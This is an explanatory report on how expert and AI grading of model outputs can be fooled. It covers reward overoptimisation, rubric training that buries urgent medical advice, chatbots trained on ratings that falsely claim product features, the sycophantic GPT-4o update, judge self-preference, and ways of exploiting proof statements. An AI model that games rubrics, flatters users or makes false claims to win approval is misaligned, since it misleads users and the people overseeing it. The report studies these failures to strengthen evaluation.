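The experts are the same in both columns and respond to quality and appeal in the same way. Only the work has changed, yet the correlation between their scores and true quality has dropped from 0.89 to 0.51. An expert check may therefore weaken as outputs become uniformly good, even if nobody is trying to fool the experts. More candidates would not help, because appeal's share is the same for 1,000 candidates as for 16.

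In extreme cases, a rubric can give every answer to a prompt full marks. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that at one point in a training run, all eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of prompt groups. The rubric could no longer separate those answers, so any difference in their training scores came from something else, such as a length penalty.

*When Rubrics Fail* (2026), which examines how well medical rubrics detect hallucinations (invented content), found that lengthening a rubric is a limited remedy. On HealthBench, questions with more criteria produced fewer ties, but the extra criteria were about as likely to break a tie the wrong way as the right way. More criteria improved detection at first, but the gains then levelled off.

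### Where the selection example could go wrong

The example assumes that the candidates become more similar in quality but still differ as much in appeal. If they also become more similar in appeal, so that its standard deviation falls to 0.15, appeal's share goes back to 20%. This is plausible for clear prose, which most leading models now write, but seems less plausible for length or layout, which developers can vary as much as they like.

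Quality and appeal may also be correlated. A lawyer who understands a contract well may explain it more clearly, in which case choosing the clearer summary is partly choosing the better one. The correlation can be negative when padding makes a summary more appealing but buries the important advice. If quality varies a lot, as in the first column, picking the top score raises expected quality whatever the correlation. But if quality is nearly uniform, picking the top score lowers expected quality once the correlation is below −0.6.

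A few outputs have enormous appeal, which the normal distribution rules out. *OPD Before RL* describes answers that gained credit by claiming to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. Scores fell when the researchers told a judge not to reward such claims alone. If one candidate in a hundred contains a trick like this, it will win most of the comparisons that include it, and appeal will account for more of the gain than the variances imply.

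The selection example's biggest simplification is that the developer picks from a fixed set of candidates. Training changes what the model produces, so it can reach combinations of features that no expert saw when giving the original verdicts. In the example, expected quality always rises with the score, though more slowly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* derives the same result and notes that this can't be the whole explanation, because measured quality eventually fell.

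### The curves for proxy and gold scores

Stiennon and colleagues had already seen human approval fall under heavy optimisation, but Gao and colleagues were the first to carefully measure how proxy scores diverge from gold-standard scores. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on these labels to serve as proxies, then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold-standard scores of the results.

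They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the proxy picks one, much as in the selection example. The other method was reinforcement learning. In both cases, the gold score followed a simple formula:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the outputs have moved from the original model's (it is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions). The gold score starts at 0, α describes how quickly it improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement wears off. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-n would reach its highest gold score of 1.25 at d = 2.5. By d = 5, the gain would be gone, although the proxy score would have kept rising.

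Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one did, though the researchers compared only two sizes.

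They attribute the eventual decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length even when the extra text no longer helps. A human expert would probably notice that a ten-page answer to a yes-or-no question is too long, so an expert check should be harder to exploit this way than a reward model.

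The gold standard was itself a reward model, so the curves show how an imitation of a grader fails rather than how a human grader does. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labelers may choose outputs that only appear to be what they want, and that the experimental setup can't capture this error.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found a similar decline in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

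Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They derived and then tested a rule of roughly this form:

achievable gain ∝ √(the smaller of K and log M)

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that the developer allows, and M is the number of comparisons. The rule closely fitted their experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons from a large reward model. Once K exceeds log M, more optimisation brings no gain and risks making the outputs worse. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. Expert comparisons can take an hour each, so developers who train on them will probably reach this ceiling early. Aouad and colleagues also observe that optimising against a reward model behaves much like choosing among normally distributed options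 using noisy feedback, so the selection example is more realistic than it looks.

### When rubric scores rise and answers get worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested rubric training on medical questions. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on AI-generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection, then graded its answers on two sets of criteria from HealthBench. One set lists what an answer to each particular question should contain. The other contains criteria that several physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

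| Qwen3-4B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Question-specific criteria | 26.6 | 32.1 |
| Criteria physicians agreed on | 54.1 | 26.0 |

Physicians wrote both sets of criteria, and the same AI judge applied both to the same answers. Expert authorship alone therefore doesn't protect a rubric from being exploited. Published work usually reports only the question-specific score, and a developer who did the same here would have reported an improvement.

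After training, the model wrote four times as much as before. In one case that called for an ambulance, its advice to call 911 first appeared after more than 2,000 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the answer was almost 11,000 characters long and failed both of the agreed criteria, one of which was that it should not bury the referral in verbose text.

Length was more a symptom than the cause, since cutting the answers by 42% did not change the second score. The paper attributes the problem to adding up points. A correct decision about whether a patient needs urgent care may earn no more points than a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to produce. A model can therefore miss the decision and make up the points with easy additions.

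The researchers checked this incentive before any training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming one more concrete item, without analysing it, raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer could lose its key advice, mention an extra item and still score higher than before. When the researchers kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit only if an answer met every criterion in a group, training recovered about a third of the loss.

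The fall from 54.1 to 26.0 may mean less than it appears to. The original model earned much of its high score with cautious answers that left out most of what the question-specific criteria required. An AI judge also marked both sets of answers, and AI judges can disagree sharply. Without a rubric, one judge preferred the original model's science answers in 1.2% of comparisons, while another preferred them in 90.3%. For medical answers, the figures were 65.7% and 93.6%. Rubric training also seemed to work well for creative and general writing, where both judges almost always preferred the trained model.

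Mahmoud and colleagues, whose judges also reversed their preference when they stopped using the rubric, offer a related explanation. In their rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to criteria that check whether its statements are true or whether it avoids something undesirable. Training raised the share of the first kind that answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. An expert who can list the facts a good answer should mention still can't list every way an answer might mislead.

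A stronger AI judge solves only part of this problem. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rejected stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger judge, but climbed to 65% with the weak one. The overall quality of the answers still fell with the stronger judge, by a little under half as much. A strong judge applies the rubric correctly, but it can't penalise a fault that the rubric doesn't mention.

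In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers rewarded a legal reasoning model almost entirely for surface appeal, such as citations and legal jargon. Over about 15,000 scored answers, this reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed close to zero. A sensible developer wouldn't train on such a score alone, but graders would produce much the same kind of score if they used the number of citations to choose between equally sound memos from good lawyers.

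### A rubric-trained model that experts preferred

One of the more encouraging results on rubric training comes from human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. An AI model extracted the rubrics from published papers, and a copy of the original model scored the plans. Then 25 machine learning experts compared plans from before and after training on 100 research goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes per comparison.

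The experts preferred the trained model's plans 70% of the time. They also thought these plans met the stated requirements better (77.1%) and would lead to better results (73.4%). When all three experts agreed, the trained model won 31 to 2.

Goel and colleagues took two precautions that probably mattered. They penalised plans longer than 750 words, so the model could not raise its score by writing more. They also had a stronger model grade the plans during development. The training score rose throughout, so on its own it gave no reason to stop training. But after about step 120 it began to diverge from the stronger model's score, and they used the version from step 100.

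The experts did find faults, preferring the trained model's plans only 43.7% of the time for clarity and 36.4% for feasibility. The training score did not reflect these faults. The training grader's scores for efficiency in cost and effort rose during training, while the stronger grader's scores fell.

The low feasibility scores matter because the Stanford reviewers of research ideas also saw only proposals, and they gave feasibility too little weight. The experts' 70% figure is good evidence that the plans improved on paper, but weaker evidence that they would lead to better research.

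### Who was satisfied in "Machine Bullshit"?

*Machine Bullshit* is often cited as evidence that models learn to mislead the people who rate them. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of statements made without regard for their truth. The paper compares chatbots before and after RLHF in the simulated shop from Liang and colleagues' experiment, where only the chatbot knows the products' features.

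After training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48%. The chatbot also became far less truthful. When Llama 3 had no information about whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, it claimed the product did in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9%. When the product definitely lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. True but misleading statements also became more common and did more harm to customers' purchasing decisions.

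Liang and colleagues had trained the chatbots on ratings from simulated customers (the AI model Llama 3.1 70B), not from people, let alone experts. The satisfaction ratings in *Machine Bullshit* almost certainly came from the same kind of simulated customer. A third model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labelled the misleading language. People who tried the same labelling task barely agreed (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.03 to 0.18), so the counts of vague or empty phrases are rather uncertain. The false claims about products are more reliable evidence, because the researchers could compare them with the true list of features.

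The study can't show how much a professional would catch. An electronics buyer with the specifications open would reject a claim that a 4K television has 8K resolution.

### The GPT-4o update

A 2025 case shows how one company weighed expert judgment against user ratings. On April 25, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

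A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed review. OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it.

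Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call." It has since committed to blocking releases over such qualitative concerns, even when user tests look good.

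The testers were OpenAI's own model designers, not lawyers or physicians, so the case is weak evidence about professional grading. But it does show why a check outside training is valuable. The user test measured, among other things, how often people pressed thumbs-up, which was close to what the update had been trained to increase, so good results were almost guaranteed and added little information. The testers' unease was new information because nobody had trained the model on their impressions.

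It's harder to say how much weight OpenAI should have given the testers beforehand, because that depends on how often testers have a vague bad feeling about updates that turn out to be fine. If they feel it about every second update, blocking releases whenever they are uneasy would stop many good ones. OpenAI has not published that rate.

### Is a check outside training safe?

Most of the failures above happened under heavy optimisation. An expert check is much harder to exploit if it never supplies a training score, developers use it only occasionally, and it changes between uses. Training can't tune the model to the check's particular weaknesses if the model never receives its verdicts. And if the experts and tasks change, whatever pleased one panel may not work on the next.

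The selection example supports this view in that light use keeps the gain in appeal small. If a developer uses experts only to choose between two versions that differ little in quality, the expected gain in appeal is about 0.24, compared with 0.76 for the best of 16. But appeal still makes up 74% of the total gain, so the experts' choice remains a poor guide to which version is better.

Some research also supports changing the check. If developers collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model k times during training, Gao and colleagues calculate that the final gold score should rise by βd log k. Each doubling of k would add the same amount, so the returns diminish quickly. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less with each round. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another approach, *Rubric Dropout*,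 which leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

By the same calculation, though, retraining on fresh labels does nothing about the error in the selection example, where the score mixes quality with unrelated appeal. If experts like long memos, a new panel will probably like them too.

A check can therefore fail the first time anyone uses it if its errors overlap with those of the training score. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online to try two versions of their shopping chatbot. One had learned from ratings that simulated customers gave before they knew whether the product was suitable, and the other from ratings they gave afterwards. No humans had taken part in training either version, so the participants were a fresh check.

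| | Trained on ratings before the outcome | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Participants' rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The participants' first ratings did not show that one chatbot was much worse. Like the simulated customers, the participants could not see the products' features, so the claims that had worked on the simulation also worked on them. Similarly, in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues, graders who had played no part in training the model accepted more wrong answers from it after training.

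These participants were ordinary shoppers without access to the facts, and professionals with the source documents should do better. But clinicians who vote in under a minute tend to choose answers that look complete, and rubric training mostly rewards completeness. Such graders' judgments could therefore overlap heavily with the training score, even if the developer consults them only once a year.

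## What makes an expert check harder to fool?

An expert check is harder to fool when it relies on something that polished writing can't change, such as errors the evaluator can already locate or the result of running a program. Hiding who made the work is worth doing, but it doesn't change how the work looks. AI assistants sometimes point out errors that every expert missed, but in other trials they led experts to wrong answers.

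### Hiding the source

Blinding keeps graders from knowing who or what made the work, so they can't reward or punish the source. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but graders could still recognize a model by its style. Si and colleagues had a language model rewrite every research proposal in one style, and experts then could not tell which were the AI's. Rewriting suits a slide deck less well, because the layout is part of what the grader should judge. Evaluators can at least ask graders to guess the source after each verdict. If the guesses are right 80% of the time, the verdicts may partly reflect what graders think of AI.

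It is hard to predict which way such attitudes will push a verdict. For *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The fair mark was 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could work out from a checklist showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or to an AI system, and the teachers then gave their own marks.

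| Suggested mark | Fair mark | Average error if a colleague suggested it | Average error if an AI suggested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (too harsh) | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5 (too lenient) | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between the teachers. The unadjusted gap is only about 14%, so the size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. The AI label made no statistically significant difference to how much teachers corrected the lenient mark.

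Megalokonomou suggests in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that people read strictness as competence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh.

The suggested mark may have mattered more than its label. If every teacher either kept the suggested 5 or gave the fair mark, the averages would mean that 46% kept the harsh mark when it came from a colleague and 53% when it came from the AI. Attributing the mark to a colleague would then have stopped only about 7 teachers in 100 from accepting it, while 46 would still have accepted a mark that the checklist contradicted. The experiment had no group without a suggested mark, so we can't tell how many teachers would have been wrong without one.

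The label in this experiment identified who had marked the work, not who had written it, so the result applies most directly to experts who review an AI grader's scores. It applies only loosely to a lawyer who suspects that an AI wrote a memo.

### Planting known errors

Evaluators can measure how often graders accept wrong work by mixing in pieces the evaluators know are wrong. Suppose a developer takes 80 sound contract summaries and changes the termination date in 40 of them. If lawyers accept 12 of the altered summaries, their false positive rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 45%. Evaluators also need the unaltered summaries, because a lawyer who rejects everything would have a false positive rate of zero. Measuring how often lawyers agree with each other can't replace this test, because they would agree perfectly if they all missed the altered date.

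In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI grader's scores to see whether experts would notice. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and said how much they agreed with each. The researchers had changed 34 of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and analysed the 26 changes they judged to be valid tests. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

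The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point ones. These rates probably overstate how well the experts catch errors, because Dong and colleagues left out any error that required knowledge from outside the video to catch.

Most planted errors are a limited test of an expert check, because the person who plants them chooses mistakes that someone can find, while training on human approval tends to leave the mistakes that graders miss. A 30% false positive rate on altered dates is weak evidence of the rate for memos that cite a real case for something the case doesn't support. The model's own past work is a better source of test items, once a slower review has found the errors in it.

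The share of flawed items also affects how many of them people catch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common. Majority votes made the problem slightly worse at 10%, as they do whenever each person is more likely to be wrong than right.

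The students had only brief training, but Epping and colleagues cite similar effects in radiology and airport baggage screening. If the effect carries over to grading, experts will miss a larger share of an AI's errors as those errors become rarer. A false positive rate measured on a batch where half the memos are wrong would then be too low for everyday work, where perhaps one memo in twenty is wrong.

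Planted items can also counteract the effect. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the ordinary images. The platform also mixed in practice images with known answers and told people whether they had labeled those correctly. People missed fewer cancerous cells among the ordinary images when half of the practice images were cancerous than when 20% were. They also raised more false alarms, which in grading would mean rejecting more sound work.

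Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no helped as well, partly because the researchers could then correct it with the known answers:

log-odds of corrected probability = a + b × log-odds of stated probability

The known answers determine a and b. For example, if a reviewer tends to underestimate the risk of error, and a and b are both 1, a stated risk of 20% becomes about 40%. The correction helps with a general tendency to under-report errors, but it can't show which memo contains the bad citation.

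### Critics and other AI assistants

An AI critic that points out possible flaws for an expert to check can help most when the expert lacks a particular piece of knowledge. One video in Dong and colleagues' study placed the copying of DNA in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation, but the AI flagged the mistake. Once a flaw like this is flagged, anyone can quickly confirm it in a biology textbook.

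Overall, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's comments. But the researcher who decided on the correct scores had also read those comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the experts' blind scores as the standard, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group took a second look without AI, so some of the gain may be due to practice.

The experts also agreed with one another more after seeing the AI's comments, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.38 to 0.50. This is weak evidence of better judgment, because people who read the same comments tend to converge whether the comments are right or wrong. The same pattern appears in a very small study in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), where four reviewers who worked from one AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it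 3, 6, 6 and 8. If the reviewer who gave the 3 had found a serious flaw, the shared critique may have led the other four to miss it.

Some trials have deliberately given experts faulty AI advice. NEJM Clinician summarises one in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. In one arm, the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions, and the physicians in that arm did significantly worse. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so general training was not enough to protect them.

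The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger effect in a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
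|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table does not show how well the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the harm from wrong ones may be smaller than the difference between the columns.

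Experts might resist bad advice better if they record their own verdict before seeing it. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study did this, and later revised 21% of their scores on the items with planted errors. Only 17% of those revisions, or roughly 4% of all scores on those items, moved away from the correct score and towards the planted one. The tasks are too different to attribute the whole contrast with the radiologists to the order of steps. But recording a verdict first takes little extra work, and it lets evaluators see how often the assistant leads experts to change a right answer to a wrong one.

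Even an honest assistant may add little to what experts can do alone. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared ways of checking whether published social science results can be reproduced. Teams assisted by AI did better than teams led by AI, but not better than teams working without it.

### Debate between models

When a single AI assistant argues for a wrong answer, nobody contradicts it. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. The model with the right answer is meant to expose the other's mistakes, so that the judge can decide by following the argument, without knowing the subject.

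*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared a single AI adviser with AI debate as aids for members of the public judging claims about COVID-19. Among those who held mainstream scientific views, the single adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, while debate did so in 8.6%.

The newest large test with people is less impressive than its headline figures make it look. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 lay people for experiments on little-known scientific topics. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

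The debate group started out less accurate than random guessing, so moving to random guessing would alone have produced more than half of its 16-point gain. The group with a single adviser could not have improved this way. The two groups' final scores differ by about 9 points, but the percentages imply only 92 and 80 participants, so that difference could easily be chance. Even at 57.6% accuracy on two-option questions, people still make many mistakes.

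Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judgments. Majority votes after the debates were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate with one another added nothing. Debate helped AI judges in some cases and hurt them in others. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that decline could be due to chance.

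Debate may be more useful during training, when each model benefits from exposing the other's tricks. Kenton and colleagues found that when they trained a model against a weak AI judge, accuracy on mathematics problems rose and then collapsed. When they trained the model through debates instead, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters most when there is no answer key, because developers then can't see when accuracy starts to collapse. But the experiment used problems with known answers, and Kenton and colleagues say it remains open whether the benefit extends to work without them. None of these debate studies used professionals judging work in their own fields.

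### Replacing the experts with AI graders

An AI grader can agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other and still be biased, because the agreement rate measures how often the grader and experts disagree but not in which direction. Developers often cite this level of agreement to defend using AI graders, which are cheap enough to check every piece of work.

Suppose experts as a group prefer model A's work in 500 of 1,000 comparisons and model B's in the other 500. A human grader and an AI grader each agree with the group 70% of the time. The human's 300 disagreements favour A half the time and B half the time, so the human still gives A a win rate of 50%. The AI's 300 disagreements all favour A, so it gives A a win rate of 80%.

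A bias that the AI grader shares with the experts, such as a taste for longer memos, doesn't show up as disagreement at all.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, looked for both kinds of bias in medicine. Eight AI models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all the answers with the writers' identities hidden. Each doubling of an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, after controlling for the question, the judge, the answer's position in the list and the model that wrote it. In simulated patient consultations, the figure was 1.7 to 3.0 places. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, but physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so it isn't yet clear how much.

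The evidence that models favour their own work is stronger, because Ansari and colleagues compared different judges' rankings of the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the model that wrote the answer

A model's self-preference is how many places higher it ranks its own answer than the other judges do on average. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Self-preference does not depend on writing good answers, since the Qwen models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, even though those answers came last overall.

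Hiding which model had written each answer did not remove the judges' self-preference, which was 1.24 places with authorship hidden and 1.15 when the researchers revealed it. Removing the rubric also made little difference. The models may write the kind of answer that they also rate highly, which would be closer to shared taste than to favouritism. Either way, a hospital choosing between models would get a distorted ranking.

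GDPval's automated grader may have the same problem. It is based on GPT-5, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that it agreed less with experts when judging work from OpenAI's more capable models. They link this to earlier evidence that models favour their own responses.

Ansari and colleagues recommend using judges from several model families and reporting each judge's results separately. If one judge in a panel of eight favors its own answer by 1.22 places, that answer's average rank moves by only about 0.15 places. But averaging can't remove a preference that all the judges share, and many of them may prefer longer answers. To find such a preference, evaluators can have the panel and a few experts grade the same answers with and without padding.

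### Running the work and waiting for results

An expert can catch some errors by using the work. Someone grading a loan spreadsheet, for example, can change the interest rate and see whether the repayments change. If the AI typed in the repayments instead of calculating them, they will stay the same, however professional the sheet looks.

Programs allow many more such trials. If a program gives wrong results on a share f of possible inputs, the chance that n random tests reveal the problem is

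chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a program fails on 1% of inputs, ten random tests will catch the problem about 10% of the time, and 300 will catch it about 95% of the time. The graders in Wen and colleagues' pilot wrote only two or three tests per program. Random tests are less likely to catch a failure that depends on one unusual input, such as a leap day, so an experienced programmer's choice of tests is valuable in those cases.

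Tests also have to stay out of training, because a model can learn to pass them without getting better at the task, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. Even then, an expert reading the code can find faults that the tests miss, as METR's maintainers did.

Advice can be tested by following it and waiting for the result, much as a program can be tested by running it. Shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment rated a bad chatbot as highly as a good one until they learned whether the products suited them. Experts' ranking of AI and human research proposals reversed once the ideas were carried out. This kind of check is harder to fool because an attractive presentation can't change whether a product has the promised feature.

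Outcomes are slow and noisy, though. Suppose clients who follow good legal memos win 60% of their cases, and clients who follow mediocre ones win 50%. Researchers would need nearly 400 cases of each kind to detect that difference reliably, with memos assigned at random so that the better ones did not go to the easier cases. Some cases would take years. Following outcomes is much more practical for sales forecasts or software, where results arrive within weeks and in large numbers.

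### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics allows the strictest check. A formal proof spells out an argument so completely that a program called a proof checker can test every step against fixed logical rules. Neither confident prose nor the author's identity affects the result.

The Kepler conjecture shows how formal proof checking differs from expert review. It states that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof that relied on lengthy computer calculations. Twelve referees spent years reviewing it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct, but they could not verify all of the calculations. Hales and his collaborators then wrote a formal proof, completed in 2014, which proof-checking software confirmed.

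The formal proof settled whether the conclusion follows from the axioms and definitions as written. People still had to judge whether the formal statement expresses the conjecture that mathematicians care about. A simple mistake can make the two differ. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. A careless author who represents revenue and costs as natural numbers could therefore prove that a company's revenue minus its costs is never negative.

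If a model is rewarded for accepted proofs and also writes the statements, such a mistake would be an obvious one to exploit. An expert should therefore settle the statement and definitions before the model starts, and check afterwards that the proof adds no assumptions. Checking a page of definitions is far easier than checking hundreds of pages of argument, but it still requires someone who understands the subject.

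Engineers can apply the same method to software by proving that a program has a stated property. A proof could show that a car's braking program always responds within 50 milliseconds, given certain assumptions about the hardware. An engineer still has to decide whether those assumptions hold in a real car, and whether 50 milliseconds is fast enough.
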